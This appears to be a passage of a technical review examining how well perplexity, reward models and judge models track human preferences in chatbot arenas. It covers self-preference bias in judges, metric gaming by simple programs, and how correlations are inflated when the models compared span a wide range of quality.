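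The team then computed the perplexity of every answer, given its request, under 56 language models. They also scored the answers with six reward models and with two judge models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each under two sets of grading instructions. The table gives Spearman correlations between human preferences and the differences in these scores between the two answers in each pair. For perplexity, a positive value means people preferred the more predictable answer.

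| Score | All 500 pairs | The 300 pairs people found most similar in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity (56 reader models) | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Reward models (six) | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Judge models (two, with two sets of instructions) | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

Even the worst reader model's perplexity scores predicted the human preferences better than GPT-4o did, although nobody had built that model to measure quality. This is probably the best evidence that people tend to prefer predictable answers.

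Even the highest correlation, 0.46, means that the best reader model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks of the preferences. Perplexity was also no longer the best predictor when people rated answers one at a time. GPT-4o's overall grade had a correlation of 0.43 with those ratings, compared with 0.38 for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B, the reader model that had done best on pairs. The correlations are not adjusted for length, so they could partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

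All three kinds of score did worse on pairs of similar quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader model, the correlation fell from 0.43 on all pairs to 0.25 on both the 300 most similar pairs and the 300 that raters disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such scores are poorly calibrated where several answers are about equally good.

Some of that fall comes from how the pairs were selected. Choosing pairs because people rated the answers alike removes most of the preference that a score could predict and leaves a larger share of chance, so even a perfect measure of quality would have a lower correlation on those pairs. The fall does show that the easier pairs contributed a good deal to the 0.43, but it doesn't show that people stop preferring predictable text when answers are equally good.

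Close pairs may be common in an arena, since different models often write similar answers. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. A proxy has to separate strong models on pairs like these, where perplexity was least informative.

### Predictable in what way?

A base model learns from encyclopaedias, forums, novels and advertisements, so text can be typical in many ways, and people may like some of them and dislike others. One way is to sound like a person talking. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the first 300 characters of a text $s$ and compared the probabilities:

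$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

"Hello!" scores above zero because GPT-2 gives it a higher probability as something a person said. Computer code scores below zero. The score is a ratio, so it would be the same if all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller. It therefore doesn't measure how predictable a text is overall.

The researchers applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets of human preferences, including one of arena votes. In all five, the preferred answers sounded less human on average, but the differences were small, at most about 4%. In the arena votes, the preferred answers scored lower in every topic. In another dataset, the preferred answers scored 3% higher for greetings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

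To see why people might prefer a less human tone, Cheng and colleagues retrained a model to sound less human and showed people its answers beside the original model's. Those who chose the new model's answers often said these were more to the point, and some disliked an AI that pretended to have feelings. People preferred the new model's answers for 40% of the prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

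These results complicate typicality bias but don't refute it. "Happy to help!" is probably one of the most predictable things a chatbot can write, yet people seem to prefer answers with fewer pleasantries. A surprise score gives good marks to both stock greetings and clear, conventional explanations, so it can't capture a preference for one over the other. Length may also matter, because texts with a less human tone tended to be longer.

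### Good perplexity from worthless text

The answers discussed so far all came from models meant to give good answers. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) examines what happens when a program is designed to get a low score without writing anything sensible. The paper focuses on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Developers of these models usually report generative perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text under a fixed reader model such as GPT-2 Large. This is the same calculation as the surprise proxy, except that there is no question.

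The average surprise of whole texts from a generator $G$, under a reader model $R$, is

$$H_\times(G,R) = H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)$$

The first term, the entropy of $G$, is higher when $G$'s output is more varied. The second is the distance between the generator's probabilities and the reader model's. A generator can therefore lower its score by writing more like the reader model or by becoming repetitive. Suppose only three texts are possible, and the reader model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that produces them in those proportions has an average surprise of 1.03 nats. A generator that always produces the most probable text gets 0.69 nats, a better score.

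Franca and Tong then wrote four simple programs that need no training. One repeats a list of the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Another draws common tokens at random for half the text, then copies that half. A third joins common five-token phrases, and the last draws every token at random. The table compares the program that repeats its list with real web text and six of the twelve trained models. The ratings in one column come from pairwise comparisons by the judge model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and those in the other come from pairwise comparisons by people. The two columns use different scales.

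| Source of text | Perplexity | Rating by Nemotron | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 2553 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Repeated list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 679 | not tested |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 1681 | 1511 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 1447 | 1451 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 | 1406 |

A list of words with no meaning had a lower perplexity than eleven of the twelve trained models. On a second collection of shorter texts, a repeated list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text. Repetition probably lowers perplexity because the reader model can copy from earlier text. The web texts were 1,024 tokens long, so the 400-entry list appeared more than twice in each. Tokens drawn at random, without repetition, had a much higher perplexity of 99.9.

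The judge models were less easily misled. Three of the four ranked every simple program below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often judged both texts in a pair to be poor, and the resulting ties left its ratings too close together to be very useful.

Nine people also compared real text and texts from the twelve trained models, but not texts from the four simple programs. They read only the first 35 words of each text, so they could not see any repetition later on. After dropping skipped pairs, Franca and Tong had 300 comparisons and treated the ratings as broad tiers. Real text came only third, which suggests that the test was coarse.

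The published figures for the twelve trained models give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and human ratings, almost the same as the 0.67 for Nemotron. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. The clearest exception is CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity but ranked ninth in the human ratings. Without it, the correlation is 0.89. Low perplexity may therefore be a reasonable sign of quality among models that reach it by writing well, but it is a bad target because a program can also reach it by repeating itself.

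### Why quality can fall at both ends

Very unpredictable text is often bad. It may be ungrammatical, off topic, or a string of random words. Very predictable text can be bad because it repeats itself or says nothing in particular. The bot in the Meena study that answered every question with "I don't know" was easy to predict, and raters never found its replies specific.

Human writing lies between these extremes. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, looked up each human-written token's rank in a language model's list of likely next tokens. The median rank was first or second, but the mean was between 50 and 155, depending on the model and the texts. People mostly choose tokens that a model ranks as likely, and occasionally choose one far down its list. A model limited to its ten most probable tokens at each step could not have produced 18% of the tokens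 people used.

A disproportionate share of the tokens ruled out in this way were parts of content words, the words that carry most of the meaning. This makes sense, because a word the reader model could have guessed adds little information. A useful answer may need an exact dosage or an unfamiliar name, and both raise the surprise score, so a vague answer that leaves them out scores better.

If quality is highest at a moderate level of surprise, the correlation between the two depends on which models a researcher includes. Suppose that answers with a surprise score of 2 nats per token have a quality of 10, answers at 1.5 or 2.5 have a quality of 9, and answers at 1 or 3 have a quality of 6. For three models at 2, 2.5 and 3, surprise and quality have a Pearson correlation of −0.96, so low surprise looks like an excellent proxy for quality. For models at 1, 1.5 and 2, the correlation is +0.96,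 and the same proxy ranks them in reverse order. For all five models together, the correlation is zero.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown where today's chatbots lie on such a curve. But if training on human preferences keeps making answers more predictable, a proxy that worked on older models could stop working on newer ones, or even reverse.

### Does the choice of reader model matter?

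Predictability depends on which reader model is used to measure it, so two reader models could rank the same competitors differently. Garcés Arias and colleagues used OPT-2.7B and then repeated their measurements with other reader models. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.88, which is high but still allows differences that matter in a ranking. In a list of ten models, for example, swapping two models three places apart and a separate pair of neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.88.

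Their texts also probably varied more than answers in an arena do, because they came from 59 settings of the procedure that picks tokens. Some settings nearly always take the most probable token, while others sample much more freely. Reader models can easily agree that output from the stricter settings is more predictable, but they might agree less about answers from two well-trained chatbots with ordinary settings.

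The *Artificial Hivemind* results suggest that a larger reader model doesn't always match human preferences better. On all pairs, Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.43 with human preferences at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Gemma 2's correlation fell from 0.43 at 2 billion parameters to 0.39 at 9 billion, while Qwen2's rose from 0.31 at half a billion to 0.41 at 72 billion. A researcher who tried all 56 reader models and reported only the best would make the proxy look better than it is. It is safer to choose the reader model in advance or report results for several. Using reader models from different companies would also help show whether any of them favours answers from related models.

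### Do voters notice repetitive writing?

The preference data so far mostly concern single answers, but a ranking has to compare models. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, compared whole models, though they measured repetitive and formulaic writing directly instead of using a reader model. They gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, and collected up to ten answers to each task from each model.

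Their score, in which a higher number means worse writing, combines four measurements. Exceeding the requested length counts for 35%, beginning many answers to the same task with the same five words for 30%, paragraphs that are too uniform in length for 20%, and stock phrases for 15%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score, at 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, at 40.6. When the researchers resampled the tasks to test the ranking, only Mistral Large kept a single rank.

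On a companion website, visitors saw two answers to the same task without the models' names and picked the sloppier one. Models that visitors picked less often got higher ratings. If visitors noticed what the score measures, models with high scores should have had low ratings. The Pearson correlation between scores and ratings was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.37, and the Spearman correlation was −0.07. The interval is so wide that visitors could have agreed moderately with the score or disagreed with it.

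The ratings were too noisy to give a clearer answer. Each model had between 142 and 181 games. Roongta and colleagues simulated the same number of games between 18 equally sloppy models and found that 90% of a model's ratings would fall between 1424 and 1577. Fifteen of the 18 real ratings were in that range. The voters may also have disagreed. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 arena voters whose individual Bradley-Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, so the rating method accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

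The models differed most in their scores for repeated openings, which ranged from 25 to 91, a far wider spread than for the other three measurements. The visitors couldn't see this difference either, because each saw only one answer from each model and couldn't tell whether the other nine began the same way. Arena voters can't see it for the same reason. If each voter hears a chatbot's coffee joke only once, the chatbot loses no votes for telling everyone the same joke.

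Repetition of this kind also doesn't mean that a model has a small vocabulary. Roongta and colleagues found that all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts used for comparison, in all four kinds of writing. Mistral Large had by far the most repetitive openings, but its vocabulary was about as varied as the average model's.

More votes alone would not settle whether people notice. The website uses Elo ratings with a fixed step size, so the ratings keep fluctuating however many votes are collected. Roongta and colleagues recommend fitting a Bradley-Terry model to about 4,500 balanced comparisons, and including about 46 language models to get a usefully narrow interval for the correlation. Testing repeated openings would also require showing voters several answers from the same model.

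## Do judge models reward predictable text?

A judge model, the most common stand-in for voters, is a language model, so it may favour answers that it can easily predict. If voters also slightly prefer predictable answers, a judge with the same preference will agree with them more often than a judge without it. But if the judge's preference is stronger than the voters', it will distort the ranking because its errors will consistently favour the same models. Testing for this requires comparing the preferences of judges and people on the same texts.

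### Comparing judges with people

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had two judge models, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, grade text from two tasks, writing sentences from data and correcting grammar. They subtracted the human score for each text from the judge's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood. The correlation was 0.38 and 0.43 on the two tasks for GPT-3.5, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama2-13B, so both judges overrated likely text. Total log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, so part of the effect could be a preference for short texts.

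In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a similar result for news summaries using average perplexity per token. Summaries that GPT-4 gave its top mark for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it marked 2 out of 5. For summaries that human experts gave the same marks, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80.

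Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made the comparison on votes from 33,000 arena battles and used it to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They computed the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the question, and sorted the battles into bins by the difference. In each bin they compared how often the judge and the voters picked answer A. Both shares may rise as A becomes more predictable, since predictable answers may be better. A judge is biased if its share rises more steeply than the voters'.

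This happened with four of the six open judges that had also competed in the arena. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, did not clearly fit the pattern. Several Llama models, which had not competed in these battles, also responded to perplexity more strongly than voters did.

Wataoka and colleagues also tested whether authorship mattered, by separating the battles that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge picked its own answers about as often as other models' answers, again except for Dolly and StableLM. On average, each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because they are predictable, not because the judges recognise them.

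The perplexity explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight judges measured, because its token probabilities were not available. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the opponent's. The OpenAssistant model is a counterexample, because it favoured predictable answers more than people did and assigned its own answers low perplexity, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. The perplexity analysis also does not control for length. Long answers often have lower perplexity, so a judge that favoured long answers more than voters did could produce the same steep curve.

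Two later studies also found that judges' verdicts correlate with predictability, but neither shows that predictability causes the verdicts. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the language of the answer affected the judge's choices even when perplexity was equal.

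Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by language models. Human raters found the two groups about equally creative, while the judge model gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Perplexity under the judge model correlated negatively with all 11 of the judge's ratings, and its strongest correlation with any human rating was −0.23. However, AI stories are usually more predictable, so a judge that favoured them for another reason could produce the same correlations.

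### How much self-preference is there to explain?

Some apparent self-preference may come from judges guessing. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, it may be biased, or it may not know which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer compared with the other model's.

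Over 37,448 pairs, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Self-preference therefore seems real in some judges, especially larger ones. Roytburg and colleagues did not test whether predictability explains the remaining self-preference.

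Some judges favour other models' answers over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other judge models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The study counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both display orders, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

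This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that judges reward text they find predictable, because a model normally finds its own writing predictable. The rule could still hold for some judges, or a stronger preference could outweigh the one for predictable text in others. The two scoring models may also have overrated some competitors' answers, in which case a judge that rejected its own answer was right.

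Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 written sentences. The models then rated one another's sets. Self-preference in the average score fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Labelling a set as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had chosen it.

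Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the perplexity account, since each model's choices had a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. The label effect shows that something other than predictability can cause self-preference, because the sets stayed the same. The blind result is weaker evidence because every set consisted of sentences from the same list, and the researchers did not measure whether each judge's own sets were more predictable to it.

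### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from all four families in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The answer from a judge's own family came from a related model, not the judge itself.

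Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from a related judge. Llama gained 3.4 and Gemma 8.4. A simpler measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others, mostly reflected answer quality. It made Qwen's judge look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi's look fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest.

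The researchers also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable as those in other answers. In a regression that already adjusted for answer length, measured quality and style, the coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.299. Adding the judge's likelihoods reduced it by 61%, to 0.116. Being from the same family raised an answer's odds by 35% before this adjustment and by 12% after it.

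This is better evidence for the perplexity account than the arena analysis, because the regression includes length, but it doesn't show that predictability caused the preference. Two Gemma models may have learned from similar examples what a good answer looks like, so the judge would both predict the other model's answer well and rate its content highly. Awuni and colleagues treat the 61% as describing how the variables move together, not as the share of the bias that predictability causes.

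### Following judges through training

If judges do reward predictable text, they may learn to do so in post-training, the steps that turn a base model into a chatbot. These steps make a model's own writing more predictable and could also make the model favor such writing when it acts as a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through these steps. For each family, they used the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and a version trained further on ranked pairs of answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final version trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check.

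Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Removing empty outputs left 1,389 stories. The other family's base model then scored how surprising each story was given its prompt, because short stories look too surprising without it. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than their base model's, and those by the trained Zephyr models were 24.0% to 24.9% less.

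To test the same models as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each one 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt just before the verdict and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged over both display orders. For each judge they fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y)$$

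where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is a story's surprise score and $L$ is its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories. With $b = -0.057$, for example, a story that is 0.40 nats per token less surprising than its rival gains 2.3 percentage points.

Even a model that cannot judge stories would produce these probabilities, so the researchers first gave each judge 60 pairs, each with a story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the real story at least 80% of the time.

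| Judge | $b$ when asked which is "better" (95% interval) | Real story preferred to scrambled, "better" | Real story preferred to scrambled, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 (−0.16 to 0.03) | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 (−0.18 to 0.03) | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 (−0.01 to 0.06) | 97% | 88% |
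| Zephyr SFT | 0.023 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 0.076 (−0.03 to 0.20) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. Most of them tended to answer "A". Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore relied mainly on the results from the "better" question.

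If training had taught the judges to reward predictable writing, $b$ would have become clearly more negative. It barely changed in OLMo-2 and increased in Zephyr. With only ten prompts, however, the study could have missed some change. Resampling the prompts 5,000 times showed that training could have increased the preference for the more predictable story by up to 2.7 points on an average pair, and by up to about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps. OLMo-2's base judge favored the more predictable story by only about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled that preference without the study detecting it.

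Sensitivity to length grew more clearly. When judges were asked which story was better, a story twice as long as its rival gained 5 points with Zephyr's base judge and 12 with its DPO judge, but lost 5 points with OLMo-2 at the start of training and 11 at the end. These figures assume that the logarithm in the formula is natural. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families increasingly favoured longer ones. On that question, the average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two display orders also rose, from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

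### Why the studies differ

The "Twin" study measured whether training changed a judge's preference for predictable text, while Wataoka and colleagues compared the preferences of finished judges with those of voters. Both results could be right if a judge acquires most of its preference for predictable text before post-training begins. OLMo-2's base judge fits this explanation because it already favoured predictable stories, but Zephyr's base judge does not fit it.

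The two studies also measured predictability differently. Wataoka and colleagues used the judge's own probabilities, as Awuni and colleagues did. Nik Khah and Bahreini used base models to measure predictability, even when the judge was a trained model. A trained judge might favour text that its training had made familiar, and a base model's scores could miss this. The judges also never evaluated stories written by models from their own family, where such familiarity should be greatest.

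Length probably explains some of the arena result, but not all of the link between likelihood and verdicts, since Awuni and colleagues still found a link after adjusting for length. The kind of text may also matter, because a surprising turn can improve a story but is more often a mistake in a chat answer. A sample of 200 pairs from ten prompts could also easily be too small to show an effect that would show up in 33,000 battles.

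The "Twin" study has no human votes on its story pairs, so it can't show whether its judges favored predictable text more than people would. A rough comparison suggests that they may not have. Zhang and colleagues estimated a typicality bias in human raters of about 14 points per nat between evenly matched answers, compared with 5 to 7 for OLMo-2's judges. However, the texts were different, and when a judge partly follows display order, its averaged probabilities are closer to 50%, which makes its other preferences look weaker.

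It is uncertain even whether the judges favor more or less predictable stories. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and models from later stages wrote more predictably, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for later models' stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for stage on the longer stories, the estimates for two of OLMo-2's three trained judges changed sign.

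A better test would compare equally good stories from one model that differ only in predictability. The researchers tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final model. Asking it for an improbable story did not make the result less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories less predictable, but one of the four they checked contradicted itself. Choosing the less predictable of its ordinary stories also gave some that made no sense. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They did not run any judges on these pairs, because a judge that made the same choices might simply be recognising better stories.

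The arena's rating formula shows how much these preferences could affect a ranking. If one model's answers were always 0.45 nats per token more predictable than an equally good rival's, a judge that favored predictable text as much as OLMo-2's base judge does would give it 52.6% of the wins, or an 18-point rating lead. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the average gain from a related judge was 6.7 percentage points, which would turn an even match into a 47-point rating lead. In the public arena table described earlier, only 63 points separated first place from tenth.

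## How closely do automatic scores follow the human ranking, and what does a high correlation show?

A judge model can have a measurable bias and still rank most models in the same order as human voters do. Developers of judge-based tests therefore check the overall ranking, usually by reporting the correlation between their scores and an arena's ratings. Correlations above 0.9 are common, but how good that is depends on which models the developers compared and how many. Researchers have reported a correlation of 0.98 for one well-known test on one set of models and 0.82 for the same test on another set.

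### How AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard work

The best-known judge-based tests date from 2023 and 2024 and originally used versions of GPT-4 as the judge. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their rules. In AlpacaEval, the model under test answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline, its own answer to the same instruction. The judge names the better answer with a single token. The test uses the probability of that token, so an uncertain verdict counts as a fraction of a win. If the judge gives the tested model probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three instructions, its win rate is 60%. A later version adjusts the win rate for answer length.

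MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 grades each of a model's answers from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the model's score is the average grade.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge, and the team sampled 500 prompts from the highest-scoring topics. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20. A clear loss counts more against a model than a narrow one.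 A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

The original judges and baselines are now several generations old. A second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and newer baselines, but Lushtaku and colleagues point out that if only one company can run a judge, that company can change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

### Scoring a model by how consistently it judges

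In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) tested each model by using it as a judge instead of having its own answers judged. A model's score depends on how consistently it prefers one competitor to another. They reasoned that a highly rated model should also judge well, and that a good judge should keep choosing the same winner when the same two models are compared on different prompts.

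Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 20 prompts and awards A a share $p$ of the contests, counting a tie as half. The variance of such a verdict is $p(1-p)$. It is largest, at 0.25, when the judge splits its verdicts evenly, and zero when one model always wins. The consistency score averages this variance over all the pairs of models and rescales it:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - 4 \times \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

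A judge that splits every pair 50–50 scores 0, and one that always picks the same winner in each pair scores 1. A 75–25 split has a variance of 0.1875 and scores 0.25.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 24 models as judges on the same 2,800 pairs of answers, which 35 mostly older models had written for Chatbot Arena. The answers covered 140 matchups between models, with 20 pairs in each. Each judge wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then extracted a verdict from it in a second prompt, because weaker models given a single prompt often started answering the visitor's question. Each matchup presented the two models equally often in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero.

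The scores were low, ranging from 0.093 for Vicuna-13B to 0.257 for Llama 3.1 405B, which correspond to typical splits of about 65–35 and 75–25. Chance accounts for part of these scores, since a judge that tossed a coin 20 times would rarely get an even split and would average about 0.05. Still, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the judges' own arena ratings was 0.91. A straight line fitted to the data predicted a model's rating with an average error of 35 points.

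This result is striking because the method uses no human votes on the answers and never checks whether a verdict is right. Without that check, however, a judge can score well for bad reasons. The formula gives the same value for $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$, so a judge that reliably prefers the worse model scores as high as one that reliably prefers the better. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be very consistent whenever one model usually wrote more than the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed judges in the prompt to ignore length but did not adjust the scores for it.

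Consistency also differs from agreement with voters. When two models are 100 rating points apart, voters should split about 64–36, which is a consistency of only 0.08, and most of the matchups were closer than that. If voters followed the published ratings exactly, their own consistency would be about 0.13 by a rough calculation, including the part due to chance. Most of the 24 judges scored higher, so the strong judges were more decisive than the voters whose ranking the score predicts.

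### Why a wide range of models raises the correlation

The 24 judges fell into three groups, and the correlation within each group was lower than 0.91, at 0.74 among the weakest models, 0.76 in the middle and 0.12 among the strongest. A correlation can drop like this even if the proxy is equally accurate in every group. In the following example, a proxy is off by exactly 30 points on every rating, first for four models whose ratings are far apart and then for four whose ratings are close together.

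| Model | Rating, wide set | Proxy | Rating, narrow set | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1030 | 1270 | 1300 |
| B | 1100 | 1070 | 1280 | 1250 |
| C | 1200 | 1170 | 1290 | 1260 |
| D | 1300 | 1330 | 1300 | 1330 |

In the wide set, the proxy gets the order right and the Pearson correlation is 0.97. In the narrow set, it puts A above both B and C, and the correlation is 0.35. The errors are the same in both sets, so only the spread of the ratings can explain the difference. If a proxy's errors are unrelated to the ratings, the correlation is

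$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $e$ is that of the errors. Here $e$ is 30, while $s$ is 112 in the wide set and 11 in the narrow one. A developer can therefore raise a correlation without improving the proxy, simply by adding some very weak models to the comparison. Statisticians call the opposite effect, the fall in correlation when a sample covers a narrower range, range restriction.

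The wide spread of ratings accounts for much of the consistency score's success. The 24 models covered 307 rating points, while the ten strongest covered 109, and nine of those ten were within 69 points of each other. A straight line predicting rating from consistency, fitted to the published figures for all 24 models, misses the ratings of the top ten by an average of 31 points. Giving all ten their average rating would be more accurate, missing by only 22. GPT-4o, which had the highest rating, came fifth in consistency, and Llama 3.1 405B came first in consistency but sixth in rating.

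The correlation of 0.12 is very uncertain. With ten models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.70, so the score might still correlate moderately with the ratings of strong models. The interval for the full set is much narrower, from about 0.80 to 0.96. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the score cannot yet separate the best models and suggest using it for smaller ones.

The range also matters when choosing which answers the judges read. When two competitors are about equally good, even a good judge splits its verdicts, so their matchup is of little use for evaluating the judge. Ramaswamy and colleagues got a correlation of 0.88 using only the ten matchups with the largest rating gaps, and 30 matchups were enough to reach 0.91. The test then needs fewer matchups, but choosing them requires knowing the competitors' ratings, so this version of the method depends on earlier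 human votes.

### The same test on different models

AlpacaEval's length-controlled version had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models that both had ranked, its developers reported in 2024. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.82 for the same version on nine models. All nine came from the arena's top 30, so they probably covered a narrower range of quality than the 38.

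The number of models may have been even smaller. AlpacaEval's published correlation is 0.8214, which nine models without ties can't produce, since the nearest possible values are 0.817 and 0.833. Seven models give exactly 0.8214 when their squared rank differences add up to 10. The figure for MT-Bench, 0.8286, fits six models. The simplest explanation is that the older tests had published scores for only some of the nine. With seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97, and swapping one pair of neighbours changes the result by 0.036. Zhao and colleagues reported 0.857 for Arena-Hard. If that figure also comes from seven models, its advantage over AlpacaEval amounts to one such swap.

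The same caution applies to Auto-Arena, Zhao and colleagues' own test. A language model writes the questions, two competitors answer and then criticise each other over three rounds, and a committee of five judge models discusses the exchange and votes. The correlation with the arena's human-preference ratings was 0.917 over nine models. It fell to 0.867 when the committee read only the first answers, which Zhao and colleagues take as proof that the debates help. But with nine models, three swaps between models in neighbouring ranks could produce the same fall.

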